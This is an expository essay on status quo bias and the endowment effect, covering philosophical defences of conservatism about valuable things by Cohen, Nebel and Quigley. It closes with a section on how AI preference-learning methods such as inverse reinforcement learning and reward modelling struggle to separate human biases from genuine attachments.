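Uncertainty can also make a whole group look biased when none of its members is. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, consider a reform that would benefit most voters, some of whom don't know that they are among the winners. Here is a version of their example with 100 voters:

| Number of voters | What the reform would do for each | What each expects | Vote |
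|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Gain of 1 | Gain of 1 | Yes |
| 20 | Gain of 1 | Loss of ⅓ | No |
| 40 | Loss of 1 | Loss of ⅓ | No |

The last 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which. Each of them therefore expects

(20 × 1 − 40 × 1) / 60 = −⅓,

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would benefit 60 people and produce a total gain of 20. If a government introduced it anyway, the 20 hidden winners would find out who they were, and a majority would vote to keep it. Nobody in this example is irrational, dislikes risk or cares about the status quo as such.

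Voters can also pass a reform that most of them will regret. Suppose 10 voters know that they will gain 3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 3 and 70 will lose about 0.67, but again none of them knows which. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.15, so everyone votes yes, and 70 people regret it. Those 70 can repeal the reform at the next vote, because they now know that they lost. When voters reject a reform, nobody learns who would have gained, so they will reject it again. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that this difference favours the status quo over time.

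They suggest that it helps explain the history of free trade in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. In each case an authoritarian government opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy. The change of heart looks like the correction of a mistake. But if businesses couldn't tell beforehand which of them would prosper, they may have been right to object, given what they knew. (Those that failed were also no longer around to complain.)

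Ciccone (2001), in a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, shows that the bias doesn't always appear. If all voters are equally uncertain, each expects the average result, so they reject only reforms that would lower total income. The bias arises in the example above because 40 people already know they will win, and the other 60 consider only the average for their own group. Uncertainty can even help a reform survive. Once free trade is in place, some workers who would have opposed it had they known how it would affect them will move into a growing industry. They will then vote to keep free trade because their new jobs depend on it.

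In both versions, later support for a change is poor evidence that the earlier opposition was irrational. People may have learned something they couldn't have known before, or they may have adapted to the new situation and would now lose by going back.

### Can a theory based on desires condemn the bias?

Suppose changing takes no money or effort, everyone knows the results, and someone still prefers an option because it is already in place. Whether this preference is irrational depends partly on where reasons come from. According to objective theories, we have reasons to want things because of what they are like. Pain is bad, for example, so we have a reason to avoid it. According to subjective theories, our reasons depend on what we want, and no desire is irrational in itself. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the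 world to a scratched finger.

Economists often rely on a subjective theory, yet many of them consider status quo bias irrational. Nebel argues that they can't justify this combination.

One possible justification is that what matters is what people would want under ideal conditions, meaning if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Nebel replies that the bias also appears in experiments where the subjects seem to have nothing relevant left to learn. A subjectivist could add that, under ideal conditions, people wouldn't know which option was the status quo. The bias would then disappear, but only because the subjectivist had assumed that the status quo is irrelevant. John Rawls similarly imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents, but he acknowledged that it takes a moral argument to show that talents are irrelevant.

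Ideal conditions would probably remove more of the bias than Nebel suggests. A fully informed person would know how they would feel after a change, and experiments by Kermer and her colleagues suggest that people often get this wrong. Some people also don't want the starting point to influence them. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students said that the framing shouldn't make much difference, they gave a subjectivist grounds for calling their choices irrational, because those choices conflicted with something else they wanted. But neither point gives a subjectivist grounds for calling a farmer irrational if he knows exactly how he would feel in town, has thought about why he wants to stay, and still wants to.

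The other possible justification is that the preference is arbitrary. The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a well-known example of an arbitrary preference. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would choose hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on another day. He knows what pain is like and has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. Most people find him irrational, and a subjectivist might say this is because it is arbitrary to treat Tuesdays differently from other days. Perhaps it is just as arbitrary to favor things because they happen to exist.

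Nebel asks what "arbitrary" could mean here. If it means that nothing about the two options supports preferring one to the other, the subjectivist is relying on the kind of reason that subjective theories exclude.

Calling a preference for the status quo arbitrary could mean that it depends on an artificial distinction. Philosophers invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before some date and blue if someone observes them after it. It would be odd to collect only grue emeralds. But "what exists now" is a more natural category, like "what happens to me", and few people think it is irrational to care about what happens to them. Still, a preference isn't sensible just because it depends on a natural category. Nebel imagines a woman called Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles, although she doesn't enjoy it. Her aim seems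 pointless, even though electric charge is about as natural a category as there is.

Finally, "arbitrary" could mean that the status quo came about for no good reason. Nebel supposes that a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right. The genie will reverse all the road signs and give drivers memories of having always driven on the right, so the change will cost nothing and cause no extra accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because the British drive there now. A subjectivist might explain this by saying that the original choice might as well have been made by tossing a coin.

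However, a past reason for choosing the left wouldn't necessarily justify Parliament in keeping it today. If left-handed legislators had chosen it out of superstition, their motive would be no reason to keep it. An attachment also isn't unreasonable just because it began by chance. Two people may become friends because a school seated them in alphabetical order, and it would be strange to tell them that their friendship is therefore arbitrary.

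A subjectivist can also accept, as the philosopher Sharon Street does, that a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays isn't irrational. But it is hard to accept this and still call people irrational for preferring the status quo.

Conflict between a person's earlier and later selves may be another ground for criticism. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having arranged a painful operation for that day. Street points out that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. A subjectivist could object to this without claiming that pain is objectively bad. But the objection wouldn't count against somebody who always prefers the town she lives in. She is happy with her town before a move and with the new one afterwards, so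 she has less conflict with her past self than most people do.

Nebel seems to be right that subjective theories give no general argument against status quo bias, though they allow us to criticise it in people who are misinformed or who don't want it to influence them. The traffic example suggests that merely being the status quo gives us little reason to keep an arrangement when changing it would be no trouble. Nebel doesn't dispute this. His defence of the bias depends on Cohen's claim that we have reason to keep valuable things, and driving on the left is not valuable for its own sake.

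### Consistency

Economists often object instead that such preferences are inconsistent. It would be inconsistent to prefer x to y and y to x at the same time, but a person with status quo bias usually prefers x when she has x and y when she has y. As Nebel explains, in Tversky and Kahneman's model she has one ranking for each starting point, so she never holds two conflicting rankings at once.

The usual argument against inconsistent preferences is that other people can exploit them. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes somebody who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose you have these preferences, hold A, and will pay $1 to swap a contract for one you prefer. You pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. You now hold A again and have $3 less. If you could foresee this and would pay anyway, something seems to be wrong with your preferences.

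Nobody can drain your money through a series of trades if you refuse to trade. If you hold x and won't swap it for y, nobody can charge you for the swap. If somebody takes x and leaves y in its place, you won't pay to swap back either. You may still lose by missing trades that would have made you better off, as the owners in the mug experiments may have done.

Reference-dependent preferences aren't always this safe, though. With three options, a person might prefer z to x when she has x, y to z when she has z, and x to y when she has y. Her ranking from each starting point is orderly, yet she will trade in a circle because she is too willing to give up what she has. In *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, Munro and Sugden therefore add a rule against such cycles to a theory of these preferences. Apart from a technical condition, they need no other restriction, and the theory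 still allows status quo bias.

Describing the options more precisely can also remove the apparent inconsistency. Nebel cites a proposal by Frederic Schick that "candy when I already have candy" and "candy when I already have a mug" are different things, so a person can value them differently. But this method would excuse almost any choice. The man who ignores Tuesdays could say that Tuesday pain is a different thing from Monday pain. The philosopher John Broome has argued that we must judge what matters before we can tell which differences count. A widow who distinguishes between keeping her house and getting an identical one has a better case than a shopper who distinguishes between two identical tins of soup because one was already in her basket. This is because houses can matter to people in a way that tins of soup don't, and that doesn't follow from any rule of consistency.

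Nebel also offers a more speculative defence, based on the work of the philosopher Larry Temkin. A long life with two years of terrible torture seems better than an equally long one with four years of slightly milder torture, which in turn seems better than one with eight years of still milder torture. After enough steps, we reach a life with very mild but long-lasting discomfort, about as bad as one extra mosquito bite a month. Each step seems to make the life worse, but the life with the mosquito bites seems better than the one with two years of terrible torture. If all these judgements are correct, the lives form a circle in which each is better than the next, so we can't rank them from best to worst. Nebel suggests that we could then compare every option with the status quo and choose the one that improves on it most.

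This proposal would make the status quo the baseline for comparing options, without giving it the advantage that people with the bias give it. Under the proposal, we should make any change that improves on the present.

### When people can't compare their options

In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* (2004), the economist Michael Mandler thinks that people often stay with what they have because they can't say which option is better. He objects to the idea that preferences change with what people own. If owners and non-owners of a mug have different preferences, it becomes impossible to judge whether a trade makes someone better or worse off. He proposes instead that preferences stay the same but are incomplete, meaning they don't rank every pair of options.

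Suppose a woman can't decide whether she would be better off as a teacher or a nurse. If she were exactly indifferent, an extra $1,000 a year for teaching would make her choose it. If she is still undecided with the extra money on offer, she isn't indifferent. The two jobs are good in such different ways that she can't rank them. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, argues that this isn't irrational, since economists have never shown that a rational person must be able to rank everything.

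A person who can't rank two careers has to be careful about switching between them. Suppose she teaches, sees no objection to becoming a nurse, and switches. Later she is offered a teaching job that pays $1,000 less than her old one. She can't rank this against nursing either, so she switches again. Each move seemed acceptable, but she is now in her old job with lower pay. She can prevent this by moving only when the new option is clearly better than her present one. She then stays in whichever of the two careers she starts in, so to an observer her preferences seem to depend on her starting point, although they never change. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, concludes that people can break the classical rules of rational preference without making themselves worse off, as long as they stick to the status quo in this way.

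The rule prevents losses but can also make her miss gains. Suppose the second offer was a teaching job that paid $1,000 more than her old one, and that only nurses could apply for it. She would have to become a nurse first, which her rule forbids because nursing isn't clearly better than teaching. If she knew about both steps, she could treat them as one and accept, since the end result is clearly better, but she misses the better-paid job if she hears of them one at a time.

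Incomplete preferences also affect what economists can infer from prices. People tend to say that a small increase in pollution would hurt far more than an equally small clean-up would help. Mandler says that if they can't put an exact price on clean air, a wide range of pollution levels, including the present one, will pass a cost-benefit test. Economists often use the lowest values people report, which produces a definite answer but leads them to recommend too little protection.

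Mandler's theory, like the one that explains the endowment effect by caution, fits the findings about tokens and well-informed car buyers. It fits less well with people's refusal to exchange one imaginary quarter for another, because anyone can compare two quarters. Those people probably just didn't bother to trade.

Nebel observes that Mandler defends a policy of staying put by its good effects, not by the value of the things people keep. The teacher in the example has no special attachment to her job. If her school closed and she became a nurse, she couldn't say she was worse off, and she would have no reason to look for another school like the old one. The residents of the German mining town were going to lose their homes whatever they did, so a rule against risky moves could no longer protect them, but they still chose to rebuild the streets they knew.

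## The case that existing things have a claim to be kept

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher at Oxford, thought that some existing things deserve to be kept, and that this gives us a reason to stick with what exists that is separate from avoiding bad trades. His conservatism concerned valuable things rather than party politics. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a more valuable one.

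### Things and the value they hold

Suppose Michelangelo had carved his David from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it to carve an Eve that everybody agreed would be more beautiful. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) uses this example to explain Cohen's view. If only the amount of beauty matters, Michelangelo should carve the Eve, but Cohen would tell him to keep the David. Somebody who gladly makes the exchange treats the statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value", in Cohen's phrase (quoted in Nebel, 2021, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*).

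The David has what Cohen calls particular value, which means it is valuable as this very statue. Only things that are good in themselves can have particular value, and everybody has a reason to keep a thing that has it, including people who have never seen it. Personal value depends on a person's relationship with the thing. A bride may keep her wedding dress even though she could buy a finer one, and Cohen was attached to an old pencil eraser that he didn't consider especially valuable. A stranger's only reason to care about the eraser is that Cohen would mind losing it.

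Nebel illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's wealth and family, but later gives him twice as many animals as before and ten more children. The new animals may well make up for the old ones, but the new children don't make up for the dead ones, even if they are just as good and Job loves them just as much.

This is a powerful example, but it gives only limited support to a principle about all valuable things. The deaths were a terrible loss to the children themselves, and we can't obviously say the same of a statue. Nebel offers the story as an analogy. To love somebody is to love that person, not just a set of qualities that somebody else might have to a higher degree. Cohen thinks we can value a painting or a college in the same way. The analogy makes this attitude easy to recognise, but it doesn't prove that paintings and colleges warrant it.

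### Extra weight for what exists

If Cohen is right, losing a good thing that exists is worse than failing to gain an equally good one. Nebel points out that critics of status quo bias usually dismiss the fact that something exists and the fact that giving it up would be a loss, but on Cohen's view both can be reasons to keep it.

Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, states the rule more exactly. Let x be the value of an existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and b the extra weight that the existing thing gets. We should replace it only if

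y − x > b.

Suppose a town hall is worth 100, and b, the extra value it has because it already exists, is 20. A new hall must then be worth more than 120 to justify demolishing the old one. Losing the hall counts as a loss of 120, while gaining an equally good one counts as a gain of 100. A town that follows this rule will behave as if it had a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.2. But the rule doesn't require anyone to be afraid of loss, and it applies equally to a hall in another country.

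Bader finds several problems with this way of putting the view. Suppose the town could build either of two new halls, worth 110 and 125. On this view, it should build the second, which is 25 points better than the old hall, and reject the first, which is only 10 points better. But if it builds the hall worth 110 by mistake, it should then keep it, because the hall worth 125 is now only 15 points better than what it has.

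Pugh and colleagues see no inconsistency in reasons that change like this, and ordinary loyalties work this way. You may have good reason not to neglect an old friend for a new one, but once you have made the new friend, you owe that person something too. Bader points out that the new hall will also get extra weight once it exists, which is harder to answer. If the town counts this in advance, both halls get 20 points and the old one loses its advantage. If it doesn't, it needs a reason for ignoring something it knows will be true.

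Bader concludes that we can't show that things themselves matter just by assigning them extra value, and that it would be better to say they have a status we should respect. Nebel develops a version of this idea, on which some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and caring about such a thing involves wanting things to go well for it. Destroying it is bad for it, but if we never create a replacement, that isn't bad for anything. So we have a reason to keep existing things that doesn't apply to creating new ones.

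The argument is convincing for people and animals. It works for a statue only if grinding up the statue is bad for the statue itself, not just for people who would have liked to see it. Nebel is inclined to accept this but doesn't insist on it.

Cohen needs some such addition, because caring about things rather than their value doesn't by itself favour the things we already have. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, discusses the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter called Jill. She cares about her paintings themselves, not as containers of value that add to the total beauty in the world, but what she loves is making new ones. She isn't conservative about her finished paintings, and might even destroy one to make another that she knows will be worse.

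Cohen's principle also seems to protect too much. A sandcastle may be valuable for its own sake, but we have no reason to preserve it forever. Nebel adds that nobody has reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a slightly more pleasant one could replace it.

### Attachment

The mining town is another problem for Cohen. The old streets were going to disappear anyway, and a copy of them in the next valley would be a new thing. A principle about keeping what exists therefore gives the residents no reason to prefer the copy to a more efficient layout.

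Nebel raises a similar problem, using the example of All Souls, the Oxford college to which Cohen belonged. In the example, the college has just admitted undergraduates, started hosting children's parties and become a Christian rock label, and we could undo these changes. A conservative would surely want to undo them, but Cohen's principle favours keeping the new college if it has any value of its own. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted that his principle favours keeping a new thing over restoring an old one, but regarded this as a shortcoming.

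Quigley thinks attachment explains these cases better. We get attached to things by becoming familiar with them, which takes time or close attention. Somebody who spends a month rebuilding a car engine may become attached to the car, while somebody absorbed in work can live in a flat for years and barely notice it. Breaking an attachment hurts, and that hurt matters morally. Attachment also outlasts its object, so the townspeople could still be attached to streets that the mine had destroyed. But it fades with time, which explains why the case for restoring a building is stronger when it was lost recently than when nobody remembers it.

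On this account, the thing need not exist. Suppose somebody has spent years designing a dream house, down to the furniture. Quigley thinks it would be better to give them that house than a very different, slightly better one, even if they would eventually like the other house slightly more. If so, we can't settle what to do just by predicting how content people will be afterwards.

The pain of losing things doesn't show that attachment is worth having, since we might do better to train ourselves out of it. Quigley's answer draws on Cohen's idea that we should accept some things as given. People who are always looking for something better tend to be unhappy, even if they often find it. Someone who stays ready to exchange their spouse for a similar but slightly better one will probably have a worse marriage. On this view, a moderate tendency to get attached is part of a good life, so a person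 who wants to do as much good as possible can accept it.

Much of the benefit comes from not making comparisons. Quigley suggests that a conservative person may start to deliberate only when things get bad enough, which from the outside looks exactly like inertia. Not reviewing the alternatives every year can be a virtue in a marriage, but it is hard to see how it could be one in choosing health insurance, because a plan doesn't get better when people stop comparing it with others.

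Quigley's argument depends partly on how much losses hurt, so evidence about recovery affects it but not Cohen's. In the forecasting experiments, people recovered from losses faster than they expected. If this is also true of losing a home, the pain is a weaker reason to stay than people think, though leading a settled life could still give them a reason to stay.

The account also barely covers valuable things that nobody is attached to. Nebel thinks we have reason to spare a beautiful planet or wilderness that no human has ever seen, even if a more beautiful one would take its place. Quigley replies that this is a theoretical idea, far from the everyday loyalty that Cohen wanted to explain. Quigley seems to describe most people's loyalties correctly, but the reply doesn't show that destroying the wilderness would be acceptable.

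### Long survival as evidence

Cohen's argument applies even when we know the replacement would be better. An older argument, which goes back to the 18th-century politician and writer Edmund Burke, is that we often don't know this, because an institution that has lasted for generations probably has merits that nobody can fully list. Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, draws on Burke to argue that laws, customs and even concepts store a society's experience. O'Hara (2016), in *Conservatism, Epistemology and Value*, derives a conservatism in Burke's tradition from scepticism about how much we can know.

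Burke's followers think age matters because it is evidence of value. Cohen denied that a thing gains particular value by lasting longer. On his view, a statue finished last week can have as strong a claim to be kept as one from the Renaissance, while a Burkean would learn almost nothing from the newer statue's survival.

A simple calculation shows when survival is good evidence. Suppose that half of all new customs are useful, and that in each generation a useful custom has a 90 percent chance of surviving and a harmful one has a 60 percent chance. After five generations, 0.9⁵ or 59 percent of the useful customs remain, and 0.6⁵ or about 8 percent of the harmful ones. A custom that has lasted this long is therefore useful with a probability of

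59 / (59 + 8) = 88 percent.

Now suppose that harmful customs benefit powerful people, who protect them so well that they also have a 90 percent chance of surviving each generation. The same custom is then no more likely to be useful than a new one. Survival is evidence of merit only if people tend to abandon what doesn't work. But the people a custom harms often can't abandon it, as with slavery, which lasted for thousands of years.

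Survival is also weak evidence of value when nobody is paying attention, as with the American teachers who never reconsidered how they split their pension contributions. Even when people pay attention, a custom may survive because it is tolerable and nobody has tried anything better. A custom that once served people well may also stop doing so when conditions change. The winding streets of the German town may have had advantages that the planners overlooked, such as shelter from the wind, but these might not carry over to another valley, or to a time when most people drive.

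The argument justifies caution better than it justifies permanent refusal. The philosopher Roger Scruton, whose conservatism is the subject of New Rambler Review's *Liberal Conservatism*, held that good things are easy to destroy but hard to create. This is a reason to try a change in one place first when we don't know why the existing arrangement works. A successful trial weakens the Burkean reason for resisting the change, but not Cohen's.

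The argument can favour change, because Bushnell distinguishes what exists now from what long experience has established. If a government abolished an old court last year, the status quo is a country without the court, but the historical evidence may favour bringing it back.

### Is Cohen's view itself a bias?

Pugh and colleagues remark in a footnote that Cohen's conservatism looks "suspiciously similar to status quo bias". They don't develop this into a full argument, and they think the worry applies more to particular value than to personal value. Cohen had already replied to this worry by noting that Bostrom and Ord, who proposed the reversal test, were concerned with judgements about consequences, while he was claiming that we shouldn't treat valuable things as mere means to more value.

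Nebel doesn't think this reply works. If we have reason to keep a valuable thing, then an outcome in which we keep it is better in at least one respect, so Cohen's view affects how we should judge consequences. Nebel therefore accepts that the view supports status quo bias and concludes that some status quo bias is rational. Somebody who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could answer the reversal test by saying that either change would damage valuable ways of life that exist now. The benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh that damage.

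This reply assumes that Cohen's principle is true, and our main evidence for the principle is that it seems right in cases like the David. If people tend to favour whatever exists, even an option on a questionnaire, that tendency may explain why the principle seems right. We should therefore look for cases that separate existence from other reasons for keeping things.

Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo carves the Eve from leftover material, so that the David survives. He then immediately thinks of an even better statue, which he can make only by destroying the Eve. Both statues exist and are beautiful, but the case for replacing the Eve seems much better than the case for replacing the David, because the Eve is new and lacks a history. They suggest that a shared history often gives a thing its personal value, and that personal value usually provides stronger reasons than particular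 value does.

Quigley borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher D. O'Brien that removes history and attachment. In one universe, a valuable object has always existed but vanishes for ever at a certain moment. In another, the same object first appears at that moment and lasts for ever. If you prefer the second universe, you may be responding to something bad about destruction itself. Quigley accepts that some people have this intuition but doubts that it is strong enough to explain our ordinary loyalty to things.

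*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who wants to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. The Eve would then be more beautiful than the David but not more valuable overall, and keeping the David would simply be choosing the better option. An observer who called this a bias would have failed to count the David's historical significance. The paper allows that we may still have a stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote them, so this explanation may not cover every case, though it seems to cover the most persuasive ones.

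### Injustice and the missing number

Cohen and Nebel both argue that a principle favouring existing things need not protect unjust privileges. Cohen, who spent much of his career arguing for equality, held that justice always takes priority over the conservative bias. Nebel adds that the principle gives no support to unjust arrangements, because it applies only to valuable things.

Good and bad things often come together. Nebel mentions Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had both slavery and the pyramids. Nebel thinks injustice usually matters more than preservation, so doing the right thing may leave us with something to regret. He also warns that people may use the principle as a rationalisation. This is a serious danger because the people best placed to enjoy an institution's charms are often those who benefit from it.

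McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, argues that Cohen's conservatism and his egalitarianism conflict at a deeper level. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, who wanted to remove inequalities that result from luck. Someone who wants to correct every effect of luck accepts little as given. Cohen can decide between the two commitments by giving justice priority, but if so much of the given world is unjust, his conservatism may rarely have any effect.

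Bader asks why existing bad things shouldn't get extra weight too, as a reason to get rid of them. Giving them that weight would have absurd results. Suppose an ugly bridge has a value of −10, and we count it as −15 because it exists. Replacing it with a bridge worth −13 would then seem an improvement. Once the new bridge exists, we count it as −18, so a bridge worth −16 seems better still, and the bridges get worse each time. Nebel's version avoids this by giving a bad thing no extra weight for or against keeping it, because we have no reason to want things to go well for something that isn't worth caring about.

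Quigley treats unjust attachments differently. Suppose suburban housing was once compatible with justice but no longer is, because of climate change and its effects on inequality. Residents who grew attached to their way of life did nothing wrong, and losing it would harm them even if justice requires the change. That harm may be a reason to change the suburbs gradually or to compensate the residents, but it doesn't justify keeping the suburbs.

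The most practical difficulty is that nobody has said how large the extra weight should be. *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post by the philosopher Harry (2007), quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how far people should follow his principle in practice when it conflicts with others. Quigley illustrates the weight with a multiplier of 1.2 and calls 3 extreme, but neither figure comes from evidence.

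Bader points out that it also matters how the extra weight varies with a thing's value. If the weight rises faster than the value, we should save one masterpiece rather than many minor works with a greater total value. If every valuable thing gets the same extra weight, we may have to save the minor works even when the masterpiece is worth more than all of them together.

Other moral principles also lack exact weights. We can't say how large a benefit justifies breaking a promise, yet we don't conclude that promises count for nothing. But promises at least have customary limits. When somebody says that an old building matters more than new homes, we can't use Cohen's view to judge whether they have given the building its proper weight or far too much.

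### Preferences that adapt

People can also become attached to a bad situation because they have no hope of a better one. The economist Amartya Sen describes a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife who come to want little more than they have. If we respect every preference for the status quo, it seems we must respect theirs too. An economist who counted all feelings of loss towards welfare would have to count the housewife's fear of losing her place in the household.

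The philosopher Dale Dorsey, whose argument Nebel discusses, thinks such preferences don't determine what is good for the people who have them. He proposes a principle he calls Independence: whether one thing is better for a person than another doesn't depend on which is more likely to happen. Preferences that show status quo bias violate this principle, since they change with what people have or expect to have.

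Dorsey applies it to a less extreme case. Erin wants to be a great dancer and spends years trying. After many rejections she takes up painting and, to avoid a life of frustration, trains herself to prefer the life of a great painter to that of a great dancer. Dorsey denies that this makes the painter's life better for her, since nothing about the two lives has changed except her chances.

Nebel replies that Independence would rule out good reasons. Switching to the metric system might be bad for the United States because Americans already use another system, and the costs of switching are real. Dorsey could restrict the principle to exclude these costs, but Nebel doubts that a narrower version would still condemn status quo bias.

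He also objects that the principle ignores what people care about now. To be a great basketball player, Nebel would need athletic ambitions that he doesn't have, and he would have to care less about philosophy. It would be strange to say that his present interests don't affect which life is better for him. Similarly, a disabled person may have projects and relationships that grew out of the disability, and may reasonably value her life more highly than she would have from a different starting point.

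We can explain what is wrong in Sen's cases without Independence. According to Nebel, the housewife has strong reasons not to want domination, because of what domination is like. Those reasons make her preference irrational whether or not domination is her status quo, so her preference doesn't settle what is good for her.

Erin's new preference is different, because a painter's life is worthwhile. If she learned that she could succeed as a dancer, she would have some reason to remain a painter, since she would otherwise lose her idea of herself as one. Nebel thinks this reason may be weak, and her reasons to dance could outweigh it. He also accepts that changing her preference may have been good for her, but this doesn't show that painting is better than dancing. Similarly, a patient may feel better because she believes she will recover, but feeling better is not evidence that she will.

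Nebel's reply works only if we can tell which situations are bad regardless of what people think of them. That is easy in cases of domination but much harder in the case of, say, a young man who gives up hope of university and becomes content on the family farm. He may have discovered what he values or merely stopped wanting what he couldn't have. We would learn more by offering him a university place and the money to attend than by asking whether he is happy.

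### From mugs to languages

The arguments from particular value, attachment and long survival give very different amounts of support to different things:

| | As a particular thing | Through attachment | Through long survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug received minutes ago | Almost none, since exact copies exist | Very little | None |
| Default pension rate | None, since it is only a means | Very little | Weak, since many people never reconsider it |
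| Family home | Some, if the house is beautiful or has a history | Often strong | Some, since the family knows that it suits them |
| Language | Strong | Strong for its speakers | Strong evidence that it works, but not that another would work less well |
| Old landscape | Often strong | Strong for people who live there | Some, if people have long used the land without ruining it |

These reasons can be outweighed. A widow who can no longer climb the stairs may be better off leaving the house where she brought up her children. But she isn't making a mistake if she sees leaving it as a loss that an equally good bungalow wouldn't make up for.

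A thing can change and still be kept. Cohen wanted All Souls to keep its character, but not to stay exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college could install electricity in a week without harming its character, while a glass tower in the main quadrangle would harm it however slowly the builders worked. A language survives new words and changes in grammar, but not the loss of all its speakers. If children are already giving it up, somebody who wants to keep the language has to oppose the status quo, for example by opening schools that teach in it.

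The case of New Coke is less clear. Nebel doubts that the original drink is valuable for its own sake, though he accepts that some people may have seen it as part of their culture. Attachment is a simpler explanation for the protests, since many of the protesters had drunk the original all their lives.

Cohen's view could justify the general pattern of the endowment effect. An owner who values a particular thing has a reason other than haggling or fear to ask for more than it is worth to a buyer. But the experimenters mostly chose objects that don't give people this reason. People have no reason to cherish a particular coin or sum of money, so the view can't justify refusing to swap one quarter for another or turning down a good bet. It also can't explain why owners asked less for the same box of candy when they heard that it was cheap in the shops.

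The laboratory result that best fits this argument is that people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes asked for more than people who had just received one. Familiarity could begin to have an effect in that time. But it can't explain why other owners, within minutes of getting their mugs, asked for about twice as much as people choosing between a mug and money were willing to take. Twenty minutes is also very little time for a mug to become part of someone's life.

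## What an AI system could conclude from human attachment to the familiar

Someone who wonders why a widow won't sell her house can ask her, and can judge her answer from experience with people. An AI system that learns what people want often has only a record of what they did. In one common method, inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's actions and looks for a reward function (a score for every outcome) that would explain them. Developers train chatbots in a similar way, by fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers. Both methods require an assumption about how what people want leads to what they do.

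### One refusal, many explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and any reward function can produce any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

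Suppose a woman refuses to sell her mug for $4, although she would take $4 over the same mug if she didn't own it. At least four explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| The mug is worth $3 to her, whether or not she owns it | She mistakenly gives losses double weight |
| The mug is worth $3 to her as a gift and $6 once it is hers | She makes no mistake |
| Nothing | She acts this way regardless of what she wants |
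| To keep the mug if it is a gift, and to sell it if it is hers | She always does the opposite of what she wants |

More observations won't help, because every row predicts the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the program can predict her perfectly.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory. Any theory that predicts the woman's actions must contain them, and the theory that she wants nothing contains almost nothing else. A realistic theory is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of her choices are errors and how large the errors are. The theory that she always acts against her wishes is about as short as the theory that she always follows them, because only two signs are reversed. Choosing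 the simplest theory therefore favours absurd theories and doesn't distinguish what somebody wants from what she wants to avoid.

The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as how much people disagree about what is rational. But people often agree about each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone, and that a program would need these assumptions too. Such assumptions easily rule out the last two rows of the table. They help less with the first two, because economists and philosophers who share most of their assumptions about human beings still disagree about whether the extra $3 is a mistake.

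An agent can also appear loss-averse without making an error or especially disliking loss, like an animal that avoids risk because a loss could be fatal. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) simulates an agent that values each unit of its resources equally but avoids risk near disaster when those resources tend to grow. An observer would measure a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) above 1, which is usually read as a sign that losses weigh more than gains.

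### Why the kind of data matters

The same problem arises in systems that learn from their users. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, while a program records only her choices. Suppose she overlooks a quarter of all successes. Options that work 80 and 40 percent of the time then seem to her to work 60 and 30 percent of the time. She will choose exactly like someone who notices every success and whose options really do work 60 and 30 percent of the time, so the program can't tell the two people apart, however many choices it records.

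Biechy and colleagues prove that intervening can reveal confirmation bias, in which people explain away bad results more readily the surer they already are. In their test, a program makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. A user without the bias gives the option up, while a sufficiently confident user with the bias keeps choosing it. The test does not detect a user who overlooks successes, because she notices failures as well as an unbiased user does.

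This test would also misclassify attachment. Somebody who goes on driving her late father's car after its fifth breakdown may know perfectly well that it is unreliable. The model has no place for caring about the car itself, so a program that used the test would call her biased. (It would also have had to sabotage the car.)

Chatbot training faces a related difficulty. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models people's choices between two answers as

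log-odds of choosing the new answer = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better the new answer is on careful reflection, β is how much attention people pay to the difference, and η is a pull towards one answer regardless of its quality. Suppose 38 percent of people choose an answer in a new format over one in a familiar format, which corresponds to log-odds of about −0.5. The new answer may be slightly worse (Δ = −0.5, β = 1, η = 0). It may also be clearly better, but lose because people like the familiar format (Δ = 1, β = 1, η = −1.5). Or it may be better still, with people noticing only half the difference (Δ = 2, β = 0.5, η = −1.5).

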